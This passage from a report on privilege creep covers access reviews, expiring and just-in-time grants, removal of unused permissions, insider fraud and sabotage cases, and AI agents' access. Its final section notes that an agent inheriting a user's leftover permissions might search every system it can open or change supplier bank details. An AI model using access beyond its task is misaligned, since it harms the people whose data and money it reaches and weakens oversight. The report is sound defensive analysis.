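The proportion of permissions that are excessive affects how many revocations are mistakes. Suppose a company has 10,000 permissions, of which 2,280 are excessive, in line with the experts' guess. Reviewers as accurate as the participants would revoke about 1,740 of the excessive permissions, but also about 870 that people need. The excessive share would fall from 22.8% to about 7%. That would be much better for security, but one in three revocations would be a mistake, and the manager would hear about most of them.

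The telecommunications company's reviewers revoked only 1.2%. Part of the difference probably comes from managers revoking access only when they are nearly certain. That is sensible for each manager, but it leaves the company with a lot of excess access. Making revocations easy to reverse would make mistakes less harmful and might change managers' decisions more than another security reminder would.

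Motivation probably matters as well. Participants' ratings of their own performance correlated fairly strongly with their accuracy (0.61), so those who did badly often knew it. Baumer and colleagues propose asking reviewers how well they think they did, as an easy way to gauge quality. In a company, though, managers may not admit to a careless review if their boss or an auditor could see the answer.

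A very fast review may also be a warning sign. The six participants who finished in six minutes or less made the department's access worse on average, with a balanced accuracy of 77.1%, compared with 87.2% before any review. But one or two extreme results can easily distort an average of six, and across all participants time had no significant correlation with accuracy. A very fast review is therefore reason to have someone check a sample of it, but not to reject it.

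Forcing reviewers to spend more effort can also fail. One interviewed expert, who managed access at an insurer, had required reviewers to write a note for each permission, and one reviewer entered question marks every time. Another expert mentioned colleagues who filtered the reminder emails and never looked at them. Several experts preferred to group related decisions, so that a reviewer can, for instance, revoke all of a former employee's access with one decision.

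### How long excessive access survives

The revocation rate and the experts' guess together give a rough idea of what a review achieves. Of the invented company's 10,000 permissions, 2,280 are excessive. If reviewers revoke 120 permissions (1.2%) and all of those are excessive, 2,160 of the remaining 9,880 are still excessive, so the excessive share falls from 22.8% to 21.9%.

A more optimistic calculation uses the 6.1% of permissions that reviewers didn't approve. If the company removed all 610 and every one was excessive, the excessive share would fall to 17.8%. But the 6.1% includes permissions that reviewers left undecided, which the company might not remove, so it isn't an observed revocation rate.

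The second condition is very unlikely to hold, since a reviewer's illness doesn't make a permission excessive. If the 490 undecided permissions are excessive at the usual rate of 22.8%, removing them all eliminates only about 112 more excessive permissions. The excessive share ends up at 21.8%, and the company also takes away about 378 permissions that people need.

The same numbers can be used to estimate how long an excessive permission lasts, using the earlier formula *T*(1/*p* − 1/2), where *T* is the time between reviews and *p* is the chance that a review catches the permission. The formula adds the average wait for the first review, *T*/2, to the average time from then until a review catches the permission. That time is *T*(1/*p* − 1), because catching the permission takes 1/*p* reviews on average.

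With 120 correct revocations, *p* is 120/2,280, or 5.3%. The table compares this with the two scenarios in which the company also removes undecided items.

| What the company removes | Excessive permissions caught | *p* | Survival with yearly reviews | Survival with quarterly reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 revoked, all excessive | 120 | 5.3% | 18.5 years | 4.6 years |
| 610 not approved, 22.8% of the undecided ones excessive | 232 | 10.2% | 9.3 years | 2.3 years |
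| 610 not approved, all excessive | 610 | 26.8% | 3.2 years | 10 months |

The telecommunications company reviewed access quarterly, so 4.6 years is closer to its practice than 18.5, if each review is a new chance to catch the permission. Reviews often aren't, because managers tend to repeat their earlier approvals.

The excessive share is also a guess about organizations in general, while the revocation rate comes from one review at one company. If only 2% of that company's permissions were excessive, its reviewers could have caught 60% of the excessive ones with the same revocation rate. An excessive permission would then last about 14 months with yearly reviews, or three and a half months with quarterly ones, and the estimate of 18.5 years would be far too pessimistic.

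Other assumptions make the estimates too optimistic. The calculation assumes that reviews cover every permission, administrators remove what reviewers revoke, and nobody grants it again. It also assumes that every excessive permission is equally likely to be discovered. If half were fairly obvious, with a 10% chance of discovery at each yearly review, and half were obscure, with a 0.5% chance, the average chance would still be about 5%. But the obvious ones would last 9.5 years on average and the obscure ones 199.5.

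No employee keeps a permission for 199.5 years, because people leave their jobs. If a tenth of employees leave each year and the company closes their accounts, departures end excessive permissions at almost twice the rate of a yearly review that catches 5.3% of them. Much of the clean-up that managers might credit to access reviews would then come from staff turnover.

When reviewers catch so little, reviewing twice as often and catching twice as much have almost the same effect. Either would cut average survival from 18.5 years to about nine. But reviewing twice as often doubles everyone's work and gives managers another reason to rubber-stamp. With yearly reviews, reviewers would have to catch two-thirds of excessive permissions to bring average survival down to one year. The participants in the experiment caught about three-quarters, but they had a page of instructions that settled every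 case, and few managers have anything like that for their own teams.

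## Access that expires without a review

In most access reviews, a permission stays in force if nobody acts on it. An organization can reverse this default, so that access ends unless someone renews it or keeps using it. Ruth's old permissions can then expire even if her manager ignores every reminder and nobody recognizes them as excessive.

Organizations make access expire without a review by giving a grant an end date, letting people switch on a powerful permission for a few hours (just-in-time access), or having software remove permissions that have gone unused for a set period.

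### Grants with an end date

At Segment, a software company, one engineering manager used to approve requests for access to cloud systems by hand. Employees kept each role until they left the company, even if they had needed it for only one task. Li reports in *Access Service* that when the company checked, employees had not used 60% of their privileged access in the previous 30 days.

Segment then built a tool for temporary access. An engineer requests one role, gives a reason, chooses a duration and picks an approver from a list of people who work closely with the system. Nobody can approve their own request, and the approver can refuse if the duration seems too long. A program removes expired access once a day.

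For unusual tasks, the engineer chooses a fixed period between one day and four weeks. For daily work, the end date can move forward each time the engineer uses the role, so they keep access as long as they seem to need it. Segment doesn't offer this extension for its more sensitive roles, which people have to request again periodically.

The number of people with privileged access fell by 90%, but some of those who lost it had needed it. More people had used the roles in the previous 30 days than held them at the end of that period, because some had finished their work and lost access. Li doesn't report how many requests engineers now make or how often an expired grant stopped their work.

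Other companies have built similar tools. ramimac.me's *Just-in-Time Cloud Access* (2023) lists 22 companies that described theirs between 2015 and 2025. It also quotes a book by Google that recommends temporary access where a system can't grant narrow enough permissions. Ruth's archive project was such a case, because the company couldn't easily limit her to a few thousand files. It could, however, have ended her access to the whole archive after three months.

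### Switching on a powerful role for a few hours

Microsoft sells a service called Privileged Identity Management for administrators' roles. A company makes a person "eligible" for a role, which gives them no power until they activate it. Microsoft describes the procedure and its settings:

1. The person requests activation for a number of hours, up to a limit that the company sets for each role. The limit can be anything from 1 to 24 hours.
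2. Depending on the settings, the person proves their identity again, writes a justification and enters a support ticket number.
3. If the role requires approval, someone else accepts or rejects the request. Microsoft recommends naming at least two approvers.
4. The role switches off when the time is up.

How much protection this gives depends on the settings. Microsoft's software doesn't check the ticket number against any ticketing system, so an administrator can type in any number. Google Cloud uses tools that evaluate its own employees' justifications for accessing customers' systems together with each person's role and the context.

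Companies also tend to set long time limits. Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026) reports that many of the firm's clients allow more than four hours even for the most powerful roles. Users can choose a shorter period but often leave the setting unchanged. Compass Security recommends a limit of 2 to 4 hours for the most powerful roles and 10 to 12 for roles that service desk staff use all day. Microsoft's *Lab 26*, a training exercise, advises choosing two hours for work that takes an hour and a half.

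Eligibility can accumulate just as permissions do. Microsoft lets companies make it permanent, while UConn limits it to a year, with extensions, according to *Managing "Just in Time" Microsoft Admin Roles via Privileged Identity Management (PIM)*. If Ruth remains eligible for every role she has ever held, she can still use her old access with only a minute's delay. The procedure for transfers therefore has to remove eligibility as well as active permissions.

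### Removing permissions that nobody uses

Netflix runs its applications in Amazon's cloud and gives each one its own role, so a role here belongs to a program rather than a group of employees. A new application starts with common, mostly harmless permissions, and Netflix's program Repokid later removes any it hasn't used. Travis McPeak, a Repokid developer, explains in Farrow's *Interview with Travis McPeak* (2018) that this spares the security team from guessing what each application needs. Developers can get a permission back after a quick conversation, because Repokid will remove it again if they don't use it.

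By default, Repokid skips roles less than 90 days old and lets a scheduled removal go ahead after seven days, according to Netflix's *AWS Least Privilege for Distributed, High-Velocity Deployment*. Repokid also saves earlier versions of each role so that an administrator can restore them.

An application that stops running eventually loses all its permissions, even if everyone has forgotten it. Ruth's nightly program would keep its permissions because it uses them every night, whether or not anybody still opens the spreadsheet.

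Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers its customers a similar check but leaves the removal to them. According to AWS's *Create an IAM Access Analyzer unused access analyzer*, the customer chooses a period of 1 to 365 days, and the tool examines only permissions that have existed for that whole period. The default is 90 days. Since 2024, the tool has also proposed a narrower set of permissions based on past use (AWS, 2024). If nobody acts on the proposal, the access stays, so the process is closer to a well-informed access review than to expiry.

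Android phones automatically withdraw permissions the owner has granted an app, such as access to the camera, if the owner hasn't used the app for "a few months". *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices* (Visontay and Jiang, 2021) doesn't give an exact period, and Google told The Register (2021) that it was vague on purpose, to make the rule harder to game. One owner found the period set to 90 days on an Android 12 phone (billauer.co.il, *Android 12*).

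These rules measure use at different levels of detail. Android checks whether the owner uses the app, so an app that someone opens every day can keep a microphone permission it never needs. Repokid's documentation describes removing access to whole cloud services that an application doesn't use. An application that uses one function of a storage service can therefore keep its other permissions for that service.

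Those leftover permissions can be numerous. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined five cloud applications and found that one had all 229 permissions for Amazon's storage service but needed only one. The study's tool, PrivLess, cut the applications' permissions by 83% to 99.8%, in one case from 3,110 to 7. The researchers ran each application before and after the cuts to check whether it still worked. Five case studies can't show what is typical, but they suggest that removing unused services isn't enough on its own.

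There is less evidence on what automatic removal does in everyday use. *What's new in Android Privacy* (N-Marandi, 2021) reports that Android reset permissions for 8.5 million apps in 14 days, but not how many owners restored them. Better evidence comes from Google's Chrome browser, which revokes a website's permission to send notifications if the site sends many and gets little response. *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome* (Agarwal) reports that total clicks on notifications barely changed in tests, so people lost little that they had been using. But a missing notification is a minor nuisance, so the tests are weak evidence about the effects of automatically removing access to a payroll system.

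### How long a two-hour job leaves access open

Suppose Ruth needs a permission for a two-hour job and never again. The table shows how long she would hold it on average under different rules. Reviews take place every 90 days, and her job can fall anywhere between two of them.

| How the access ends | Average time open |
|---|---|
| Two-hour activation | 2 hours |
| 8-hour grant | 8 hours |
| One-day grant, with removal by a program that runs once a day | 36 hours |
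| 90-day review that catches every unneeded permission | 1,080 hours (45 days) |
| Removal after 90 days without use | 2,162 hours (90 days) |
| 90-day review that catches 5.3% | about 40,000 hours (4.6 years) |

The 8-hour grant leaves the permission open six hours longer than necessary. Even a perfect quarterly review leaves it open 135 times as long as the grant does. The last row uses the earlier rough estimate of how much reviewers catch.

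Removing permissions after 90 days without use is slower than a perfect quarterly review, because it always takes the full 90 days. But according to the earlier formula, reviewers would have to catch two-thirds of unneeded permissions to match that speed.

The advantage shrinks if Ruth does the job often. With one 8-hour grant a week, she would have access for 416 hours a year, about 5% of the time, but would have to make 52 requests. If she did the job every working day, the grants would cover most of her working hours, and the main benefit would be that nobody could use the permission at night.

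The number of hours Ruth's access is open is a fair measure of the risk from an intruder who takes over her account at a random moment. It works poorly for the risk from Ruth herself, because she could do the damage during the two hours when she is supposed to have access.

### Interruptions and rare tasks

Expiry will sometimes stop work at a bad moment. If Ruth gets a four-week grant on 3 December, it ends on 31 December, just as she is closing the accounts. Segment's tool reminds people before their access expires, and Netflix wants developers to be able to postpone or block a removal. Companies could also avoid many problems by ending grants on an ordinary weekday morning, when approvers are at work.

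Some software is useful because nobody has to open it. The Register cites a child-safety app that relies on location data and would stop working if that access expired. Since Android 12, phones also shut down unused apps, so they can't run background jobs or send alerts, according to the Android Open Source Project. Developers of such apps can ask the owner to turn the rule off. This protects important apps, but it also lets developers keep permissions indefinitely if owners agree without thinking.

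Rare tasks are harder to handle because even a long waiting period can be too short. If Ruth closes the accounts on 8 January one year and 15 January the next, the permission would look unused in the week before she needs it, even with Amazon's maximum of 365 days.

Gaps in the records have a similar effect. Security Boulevard's *Least privilege automated and gift wrapped for you* (2021) warns that Amazon's activity log omits many actions, so a set of permissions built from it may lack a vital one.

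Netflix excludes applications with rare but necessary permissions and reviews them by hand. McPeak said there were relatively few. AWS customers can exclude accounts by label. Each exclusion should have an owner and an end date, or excluded accounts and applications will keep access they no longer need.

For people, just-in-time access often works better. Ruth can stay eligible all year to close the accounts, then activate the permission in January. Programs in Microsoft's cloud can't do this because, according to Microsoft, they can't perform the activation steps, so a program that runs once a year still needs an exclusion or someone to grant its access in time.

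### Renewals that everyone approves

Approvers can rubber-stamp renewals, just as managers rubber-stamp reviews. Microsoft's service lets them approve role requests in bulk. Compass Security advises against requiring approval for roles that people use daily, because doing so adds little protection and tires the approvers.

Still, expiry works better than a review when approvers are careless. Access ends unless someone asks for it again, and people seldom ask for access they have forgotten. Even if Segment's approvers had accepted every request, most of the 60% of access that nobody was using would probably have ended, whereas the same approvers would have kept all of it in a review.

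The number of renewal requests limits this approach. If each of the 345 permissions an average user holds at the financial company expired every four weeks, that user would need almost 4,500 renewals a year. Frequent renewal is practical only for a few powerful permissions, or for roles that bundle many permissions. Ordinary access can last longer or renew automatically when used.

### Emergency access that becomes routine

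People need a way around strict access limits when a system fails at night or a patient is unconscious. Hospitals call this break-the-glass access. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* lists the usual conditions: the clinician gives a reason, the system records the access, and someone reviews it afterwards.

The review is the weak part. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the logs of a hospital's patient records and found that staff bypassed the normal rules too often for this to count as exceptional. The log was too large, and too many of the recorded reasons were uninformative, for anyone to realistically check it for misuse. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites Norwegian figures in which 12,298 staff, about 45% of users, had authorized themselves to open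 roughly half of 100,000 patient records.

When people use emergency access this often, the normal rules are probably too narrow. Rostad and Edsberg used the informative reasons people gave to work out which needs the hospital should meet through ordinary access. An organization that does this regularly can keep emergency access rare enough to investigate each use.

Emergency access also needs an end date. In an example from Google Cloud, an administrator adds an engineer to an emergency group and removes them once the problem is over. If the administrator forgets, the engineer keeps access to powerful functions. Google's groups also support membership that expires, which is safer.

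Security specialists disagree about whether emergency accounts should have permanent privileges. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) argues against this and proposes accounts that can only request temporary access, with several approvers and an immediate alert. Compass Security would allow permanent roles, but only for emergency accounts. This exception seems justified, since the approval system may itself have failed. One or two such accounts are enough, and any sign-in to them should alert the security team.

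### Decisions that expiry can't make

Someone still has to judge what belongs in a shared role. If one buyer uses the sales database every day, usage records suggest that the purchasing role needs it, although the other buyers don't. Software can list who uses what, but a person has to decide whether to split the role or give that buyer a separate permission. KuppingerCole observes that companies create roles but rarely trim, split or retire them. Expiry at Segment had the same limitation, because a temporary grant of a broad role still included everything in it.

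Expiry also does little when someone regularly uses two permissions that conflict. If Ruth sets up suppliers and approves payments every week, a rule that renews access whenever it is used will let her keep both permissions indefinitely. Making the permissions temporary doesn't fix this, because she could set up a false supplier on Monday, let that permission lapse, and approve the payment on Tuesday without ever holding both at once. The company has to check which permissions she is eligible for and what she did earlier, and someone has to decide which of the two duties to give to a colleague.

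In their proposal for AI agents, Parkinson and colleagues treat repeated requests for the same permission as evidence that the work requires it, but not that permanent access is safe. The owner therefore decides how to respond. The same rule would suit employees. If Ruth activates a powerful permission every Monday, her manager might make it permanent, keep it temporary despite the inconvenience, or change the task so that she no longer needs it.

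## Insider incidents and the controls that would have stopped them

Accounts of privilege creep often cite famous cases of fraud, theft and sabotage by employees. Whether better access management would have prevented a case depends on what access the person used, how they got it and whether they still needed it. Timing also matters, because removing access even a day late may not prevent the harm.

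### Two traders who had worked in support

Jérôme Kerviel at Société Générale and Kweku Adoboli at UBS both worked in support functions, which record and check trades, before they became traders. Both then hid enormous bets from their employers. Kerviel's cost Société Générale €4.9 billion in January 2008, and Adoboli's cost UBS $2.3 billion in 2011. The investigations suggest that they used a trader's normal access and a good knowledge of how colleagues checked trades, rather than permissions left over from their old jobs, like those Ruth could have used.

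Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), the bank's internal inspection report, describes how Kerviel made large real bets on share indexes and entered fictitious trades that appeared to cancel them out. The inspectors found 947 of these, plus another 115 that hid his profits and losses. On 1 March 2007, for example, he recorded buying 2,266,500 shares in one company at €63 and selling them at €53. This created a false loss of €22.7 million to offset real profits.

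Kerviel avoided checks by choosing trades that nobody would examine for a while. Support staff did not confirm trades with distant start dates until a few days before those dates, so he cancelled the trades before then and entered new ones. He also used a subsidiary of the bank as the supposed other party, because staff compared the two companies' records only once a month.

If he had kept permissions from his support job, he might have been able to confirm the false trades himself. He would then have had less reason to keep cancelling them or to forge seven emails to satisfy colleagues who asked questions. Early reports said he had used other people's access codes, but the inspectors found no case in which he used someone's ID without that person's knowledge. That finding doesn't rule out that a colleague let him use one.

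In one of his methods, Kerviel used a function for adjusting the calculated value of trades, which the bank normally reserved for trading assistants. The software let any trader use it, so he didn't need to have kept the access from an earlier job, although it looks as if he did. Comparing his permissions with those of other traders would have shown nothing unusual.

Removing the function from all traders would have been sensible but might not have stopped Kerviel. The inspectors listed nine fraudulent adjustments, all larger than €50 million, and found that his trading assistant had entered seven adjustments above that amount. If those seven are among the nine, removing traders' access would have prevented only two. The inspectors suspected that the assistant was an accomplice but couldn't question him because of the criminal investigation, so they left the matter to the courts.

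Adoboli's methods were similar. According to the *Final Notice* (2012) to UBS from the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, he recorded real trades late, invented trades with distant settlement dates, and entered trades with an unnamed "internal" partner. The software didn't require a matching entry from the part of UBS supposedly on the other side.

None of this requires permissions from a support job. According to the *Final Notice* (2015) from the FCA, the FSA's successor, Adoboli had held regulatory approval for his role since November 2007, so by 2011 he had been out of support work for years. He also depended on support staff accepting his explanations. In August 2011 he asked them to temporarily leave $1.6 billion of profits and losses out of the desk's results, and a junior employee didn't adequately challenge the requests. A jury convicted him of two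 counts of fraud and acquitted him of four counts of false accounting.

An access review would probably have approved both men's permissions, and rightly, because traders have to enter trades. But they had also kept knowledge, which an employer can't revoke but can make less useful. Kerviel knew that staff checked value adjustments only at the end of the month, so he cancelled his before then. Checks on random days would have made that much riskier.

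The bank also lacked basic, routine checks on unusually large positions, cancelled trades and trades with distant start dates. The inspectors thought such checks would probably have exposed the fraud. Finextra's *Government report alleges risk and security failures at SocGen* reports that France's banking commission had recommended stronger security after inspections in 2006 and 2007.

UBS had a warning too. After Kerviel's losses became public, it reviewed its own controls and found that its reports on cancelled and amended trades were a poor way to spot unusual patterns. The reviewers also suggested a separate review of the exchange-traded funds business, where Adoboli worked. But they found no weakness that someone could systematically exploit over a long period.

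### When the person doing the checks moves

At both banks, the important job changes were among supervisors. Kerviel's manager resigned in January 2007, and the bank didn't replace him until April. For most of that time, the desk's most senior trader signed off the monthly results without really checking them. In March, Kerviel approved the results of his own main account. By the end of that month, he had built up a hidden position of €5.5 billion.

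UBS moved Adoboli's desk to another division in April 2011 and gave it a supervisor based in the United States. The control software kept sending reports on cancelled, amended and late fund trades to the previous supervisor, who was no longer responsible for the desk. The equivalent report for futures didn't work until 26 August. From then on, it went only to the traders whose work it was meant to check.

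Fixing those reports might not have been enough. Adoboli's desk exceeded its risk limits four times between 23 June and 15 July, and on one of those occasions the supervisor congratulated the traders on the day's profit while reminding them to get permission first. Still, a report has almost no chance of working if it goes to the wrong person.

When someone changes roles or leaves, organizations usually review what access that person should lose. If the person is a supervisor, they should also identify which checks the supervisor performed and who will perform them from the next day. Doing this at Société Générale would have exposed the gap in supervision in January 2007, before most of the damage occurred.

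### Former employees who could still get in

Block, which owns the payment service Cash App, disclosed in April 2022 that a former employee had downloaded reports about customers of Cash App's investing service the previous December. The reports contained names, brokerage account numbers and, for some customers, details of their investments. Block contacted about 8.2 million current and former customers.

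The employee had used these reports regularly as part of the job, so an access review a few months earlier would have correctly approved the access. Closing the employee's accounts on their last day would have prevented the download, assuming they used their own login. Block didn't disclose how long the employee kept access after leaving, so it's unclear whether a 24-hour deadline for closing accounts would have been fast enough.

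For Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, 24 hours would have been far too long. The twin brothers worked as engineers for Opexus, a contractor that supplied software to more than 45 US federal agencies and stored data for some of them. Opexus fired both in an online meeting on 18 February 2025. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives approximate times for what followed:

| Time | Event |
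|---|---|
| 4:50 p.m. | Opexus has fired both brothers and cuts off Sohaib's remote connection and Windows account |
| 4:55 p.m. | Sohaib tries to connect and fails; Muneeb connects and tells him so |
| 4:56 p.m. | Muneeb locks other users out of a government database and orders its deletion |
| 4:56 to 5:52 p.m. | Muneeb deletes about 96 databases |
| 6:22 to 6:28 p.m. | Muneeb copies 1,805 government files from his work laptop to a USB drive |

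That is one database every 35 seconds. The company's procedure for revoking access evidently worked for Sohaib but not for his brother, who was dismissed in the same meeting. A letter from the Senate HELP Committee places the alleged destruction before "these individuals" lost access, but according to the indictment, Sohaib had already lost his.

Investigators disagree on some details. The security firm Mandiant found that Muneeb deleted one database and then 33 others while the meeting was still going on, according to *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025), a Bloomberg report reprinted in Claims Journal. Prosecutors later counted about 96 deleted databases and put the first deletion minutes after the firing. Both timings could be right if the meeting continued after the brothers learned that they had lost their jobs.

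In either version of events, Opexus needed to close both men's access by the time it told them they were fired. NIST's advice to disable accounts before a dismissal makes most sense in this case. In CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*, Opexus said that the terminations "were not handled in an appropriate manner" and that it had retrained its human resources staff.

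Requiring a second person to approve each deletion could have limited the damage if the first control failed. An engineer may occasionally need to delete a government database but hardly needs the power to delete dozens in an hour without approval. If Opexus had required this, Muneeb's open connection would have been much less dangerous. Neither control would have cut off his access to files already on his laptop. For that, the company would have had to lock the laptop remotely.

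Muneeb pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud on 15 April 2026, according to the Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. A jury convicted Sohaib on 7 May of password trafficking, illegal possession of a firearm and conspiracy to commit computer fraud, according to the department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion*. His sentencing was originally scheduled for 9 September. The case page, last updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing on 16 December 2026 but not which brother it is for.

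The password charge concerns events on 1 February, when both men still had their jobs. Muneeb asked for the password of a person who had filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Sohaib looked it up in the commission's database, and someone then used it to get into that person's email. Prompt action on 18 February would have come too late to stop this. Opexus could have prevented the lookup by storing passwords only in scrambled form, so that even an engineer with full access to the database couldn't read them.

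Better vetting might have stopped Opexus from hiring the brothers. Both had pleaded guilty to hacking-related crimes in June 2015, but the company's background checks covered only the seven years before it hired them in 2023 and 2024. Opexus has since extended the period to ten years, which would have covered those convictions.

Closing a former worker's accounts isn't always enough. The Justice Department's *Former contractor admits to hacking employer in retaliation for termination* describes a man who was dismissed from an IT department in May 2021 and got new login details by impersonating another contractor. He then reset about 2,500 passwords and locked thousands of people out of their computers. The company needed a reliable way to verify who was asking for a login, because even a perfect list of his old permissions wouldn't have helped.

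### Access that was too broad from the start

Desjardins, a Canadian financial cooperative, disclosed in 2019 that an employee in its marketing department had stolen customers' personal data. Canada's privacy commissioner found in 2020 that the theft had lasted at least 26 months and affected nearly 9.7 million people. The employee wasn't supposed to have access to much of this information. Colleagues who were authorized to use it had copied it, as part of their work, from a restricted database to a shared drive that the employee could open.

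This resembles privilege creep, except that the data spread while the employee's permissions stayed the same. A manager who reviewed the restricted database would have found nothing wrong with its list of users. Someone reviewing the shared drive would have seen a marketing employee with access to a marketing folder, and would have noticed the problem only if they knew what the folder contained.

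Desjardins could have prevented much of the theft by keeping confidential data off the shared drive, or by deleting copies automatically after a few days. Software that blocked or flagged large transfers to USB drives could also have stopped the theft early, even if the wrong people could still open the folder. Revoking the employee's access after a job change wouldn't have helped, because the thefts took place while the employee worked in marketing.

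Charles Littlejohn had a stronger claim to the access he misused. He worked for an IRS contractor and could see tax records with people's names attached. He took Donald Trump's tax returns and gave them to *The New York Times*, then gave ProPublica the records of thousands of other wealthy people. In January 2024 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison.

According to prosecutors, Littlejohn sought the job to get at Trump's returns. His access came with that job rather than an earlier one, and he used it while he still worked there. The IRS audits that found active accounts for former contractors therefore concern a different weakness.

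Narrower access might still have helped. An analyst can often study tax data without knowing whose it is, so the IRS could have required separate approval to see names. Someone would then have had a chance to ask why a contractor wanted the president's tax returns. Hiding names wouldn't work for every task, though, and a determined insider can invent a reason for a request. Monitoring was less certain to catch him, because he used broad searches to hide what he was looking for and sent the data to a private website to avoid the checks on large downloads.

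### Sorting the cases

The table separates permissions accumulated over several jobs, access kept after departure, and authorized access that was misused. The Akhter case appears twice because it involved two kinds of access.

| Incident | Was the access still needed? | Control most likely to have worked in time | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerviel | Yes, for entering trades; no, for value adjustments | Checks on cancelled and distant-dated trades | Authorized access misused |
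| Adoboli | Yes | Required matching entries; reports to the right supervisor | Authorized access misused |
| Cash App | No, the job had ended | Closing accounts on the last day | Kept after departure |
| Akhters, deleted databases | No, the jobs had ended minutes earlier | Closing both accounts before the meeting | Kept after departure |
| Akhters, password lookup | Probably, for database work | Storing passwords in unreadable form | Authorized access misused |
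| Desjardins | No, for the confidential data | Keeping that data off the shared drive | Too broad, but not accumulated |
| Littlejohn | Partly | Approval to see names | Authorized access misused |

None of these cases clearly involves permissions that someone accumulated by changing jobs. Desjardins comes closest in effect, because an employee ended up with access that nobody had deliberately granted. Kerviel's access to value adjustments was also excessive, but it came with the trading systems.

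The cases are much stronger evidence for promptly removing access when people leave than for reviewing it periodically. A yearly or quarterly review would not have stopped Muneeb Akhter, who needed his access until the afternoon he lost his job. It might have helped at Desjardins, where the theft went on for more than two years, but only if the reviewer had looked inside the shared folder.

### Why famous cases can't give a rate

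The six cases in the table don't show that accumulated permissions are harmless. If such permissions played a part in 30% of all insider incidents, a random sample of six would still include no such incident about 12% of the time. Even if the six cases were a random sample, they would be compatible with any share up to about 39%.

Publicly known insider incidents aren't a random sample. People know about them because the losses were huge, the victims had to notify millions of customers, or prosecutors brought charges. An employee who uses an old permission to steal €5,000 is more likely to lose the job quietly.

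Public cases can give a distorted picture of how common each kind of incident is. Suppose that, of 1,000 incidents, 300 involve accumulated permissions and 700 involve access that the person's current job requires. If 1 in 100 of the first group and 1 in 20 of the second become public, newspapers will report 3 cases from the first group and 35 from the second. Accumulated permissions would then account for 30% of all incidents but only 8% of the public ones. The bias could also run the other way, since a company's failure to remove old access makes a good story.

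Collections of cases are better than a few famous ones, but they share some of their problems. The best known come from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme, which has studied insider crime since the early 2000s. In a study published in 2005, CERT and the US Secret Service examined 49 cases of computer sabotage. Fewer than half of the insiders had authorized access at the time of the sabotage, and 59% were former employees or contractors.

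An earlier study by the same two organizations looked at 23 incidents in banking and finance and found almost the opposite. In 78% of them, the insiders were authorized users with active accounts. The difference makes sense because sabotage is often revenge for a dismissal, while someone who steals money usually does better by keeping the job. The share of incidents involving former employees therefore depends heavily on which crimes a researcher includes. Both studies are also about two decades old and relied on cases known to the authorities.

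Neither figure shows how often accumulated permissions contribute to insider incidents. If Ruth used her old purchasing access to change a supplier's bank details and then approved a payment to herself, she would be an authorized user with an active account. A researcher would group her with Littlejohn unless someone had checked which of her permissions her current job required. Privilege creep can therefore be common in these incidents without appearing in the data.

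Insider cases also leave out much of the harm that old permissions can cause. If an intruder takes over Ruth's account and uses her old permissions, researchers will probably classify the incident as an outside attack.

To find out how often accumulated permissions matter, investigators would have to record when the person received each permission used in an incident, what job they had then, and whether their current job still required it. Companies could do this for their own incidents, including small ones that never reach a court, if they had a history of access changes and a manager who could explain what the person's job required at the time.

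## Joining, moving and leaving for AI agents

An AI agent can have its own account, like the service account that runs Ruth's nightly program, or it can act with the permissions of the person it works for. If it has its own account, somebody has to grant, change and remove its access, much as they would for an employee. If it acts as Ruth, nobody has to grant it anything, and it can do whatever she can.

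### Acting with a user's permissions

Suppose Ruth, now a team leader in finance, asks an agent to send her a list of overdue invoices every Monday. The agent needs permission only to read invoices and to send her messages. If it signs in as Ruth, it can also approve payments. Because nobody removed her purchasing access when she returned to finance, the agent inherits that privilege creep too and can change suppliers' bank details.

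Cleaning up Ruth's access would solve only part of the problem. In the earlier model of job changes, an employee who moved four times without losing any access held 160 permissions and needed 40. An agent acting for that employee on a task that needs two permissions would have 158 too many. If a perfect access review cut the employee's permissions to 40, the agent would still have 38 too many, or 95% of its total, because a job requires far more access than one task does.

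Leftover access may also matter more when an agent has it. Ruth has forgotten about the old invoice archive, but an agent looking for a missing invoice might search every system it can open. In *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026), an executive at the security company Illumio describes agents as "highly persistent in pursuing a goal".

Agents that people install on their own computers depend heavily on the user's access. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenClaw and similar agents, which need the user's account credentials, local files and keys to online services. Agents on a company platform can have narrower access. In Microsoft's system, an agent can use an application on someone's behalf only after it has been given delegated permission for that application, according to *Microsoft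 Entra Agent ID*, a website that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. An administrator could therefore withhold permission for the payment software, but permission to read any file that Ruth can open would still include the archive.

According to the same website, the Microsoft access rules that a company writes for agent identities don't apply when an agent acts on a user's behalf, because the system then treats the user as the one signing in. The company has to cover such agents with its rules for users.

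Borrowed access also makes it harder to tell from the records whether a person or an agent acted. In a January 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, more than two-thirds of organizations couldn't clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. Aembit, which sells access management for software, paid for the survey of 228 IT and security professionals. If Ruth's agent opens the purchasing database every Monday, the log may show that Ruth uses it. Her old permission then won't appear on a list of unused access, and a rule that renews access when it is used will keep renewing hers.

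Giving the agent its own account avoids these problems but can create another. If a finance agent can read every payment and answers questions from anyone, a clerk can use it to learn about payments that the clerk can't view in the payment software. An agent that serves several people therefore has to check what each of them is allowed to see, as well as its own permissions.

### Registering an agent

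The employee procedure has a rough equivalent for agents with their own accounts:

| Stage | Employee | AI agent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining | Human resources creates a personnel record | Someone registers the agent with an owner, a purpose and an end date | An agent can run without a record |
| Moving | The employee changes jobs | The agent gets a new task, tool, model version or instruction | Changes are frequent and may leave no trace |
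| Leaving | The employee has a last working day | The task ends, the agent retires or its owner departs | Copies, credentials and stored memory can remain |

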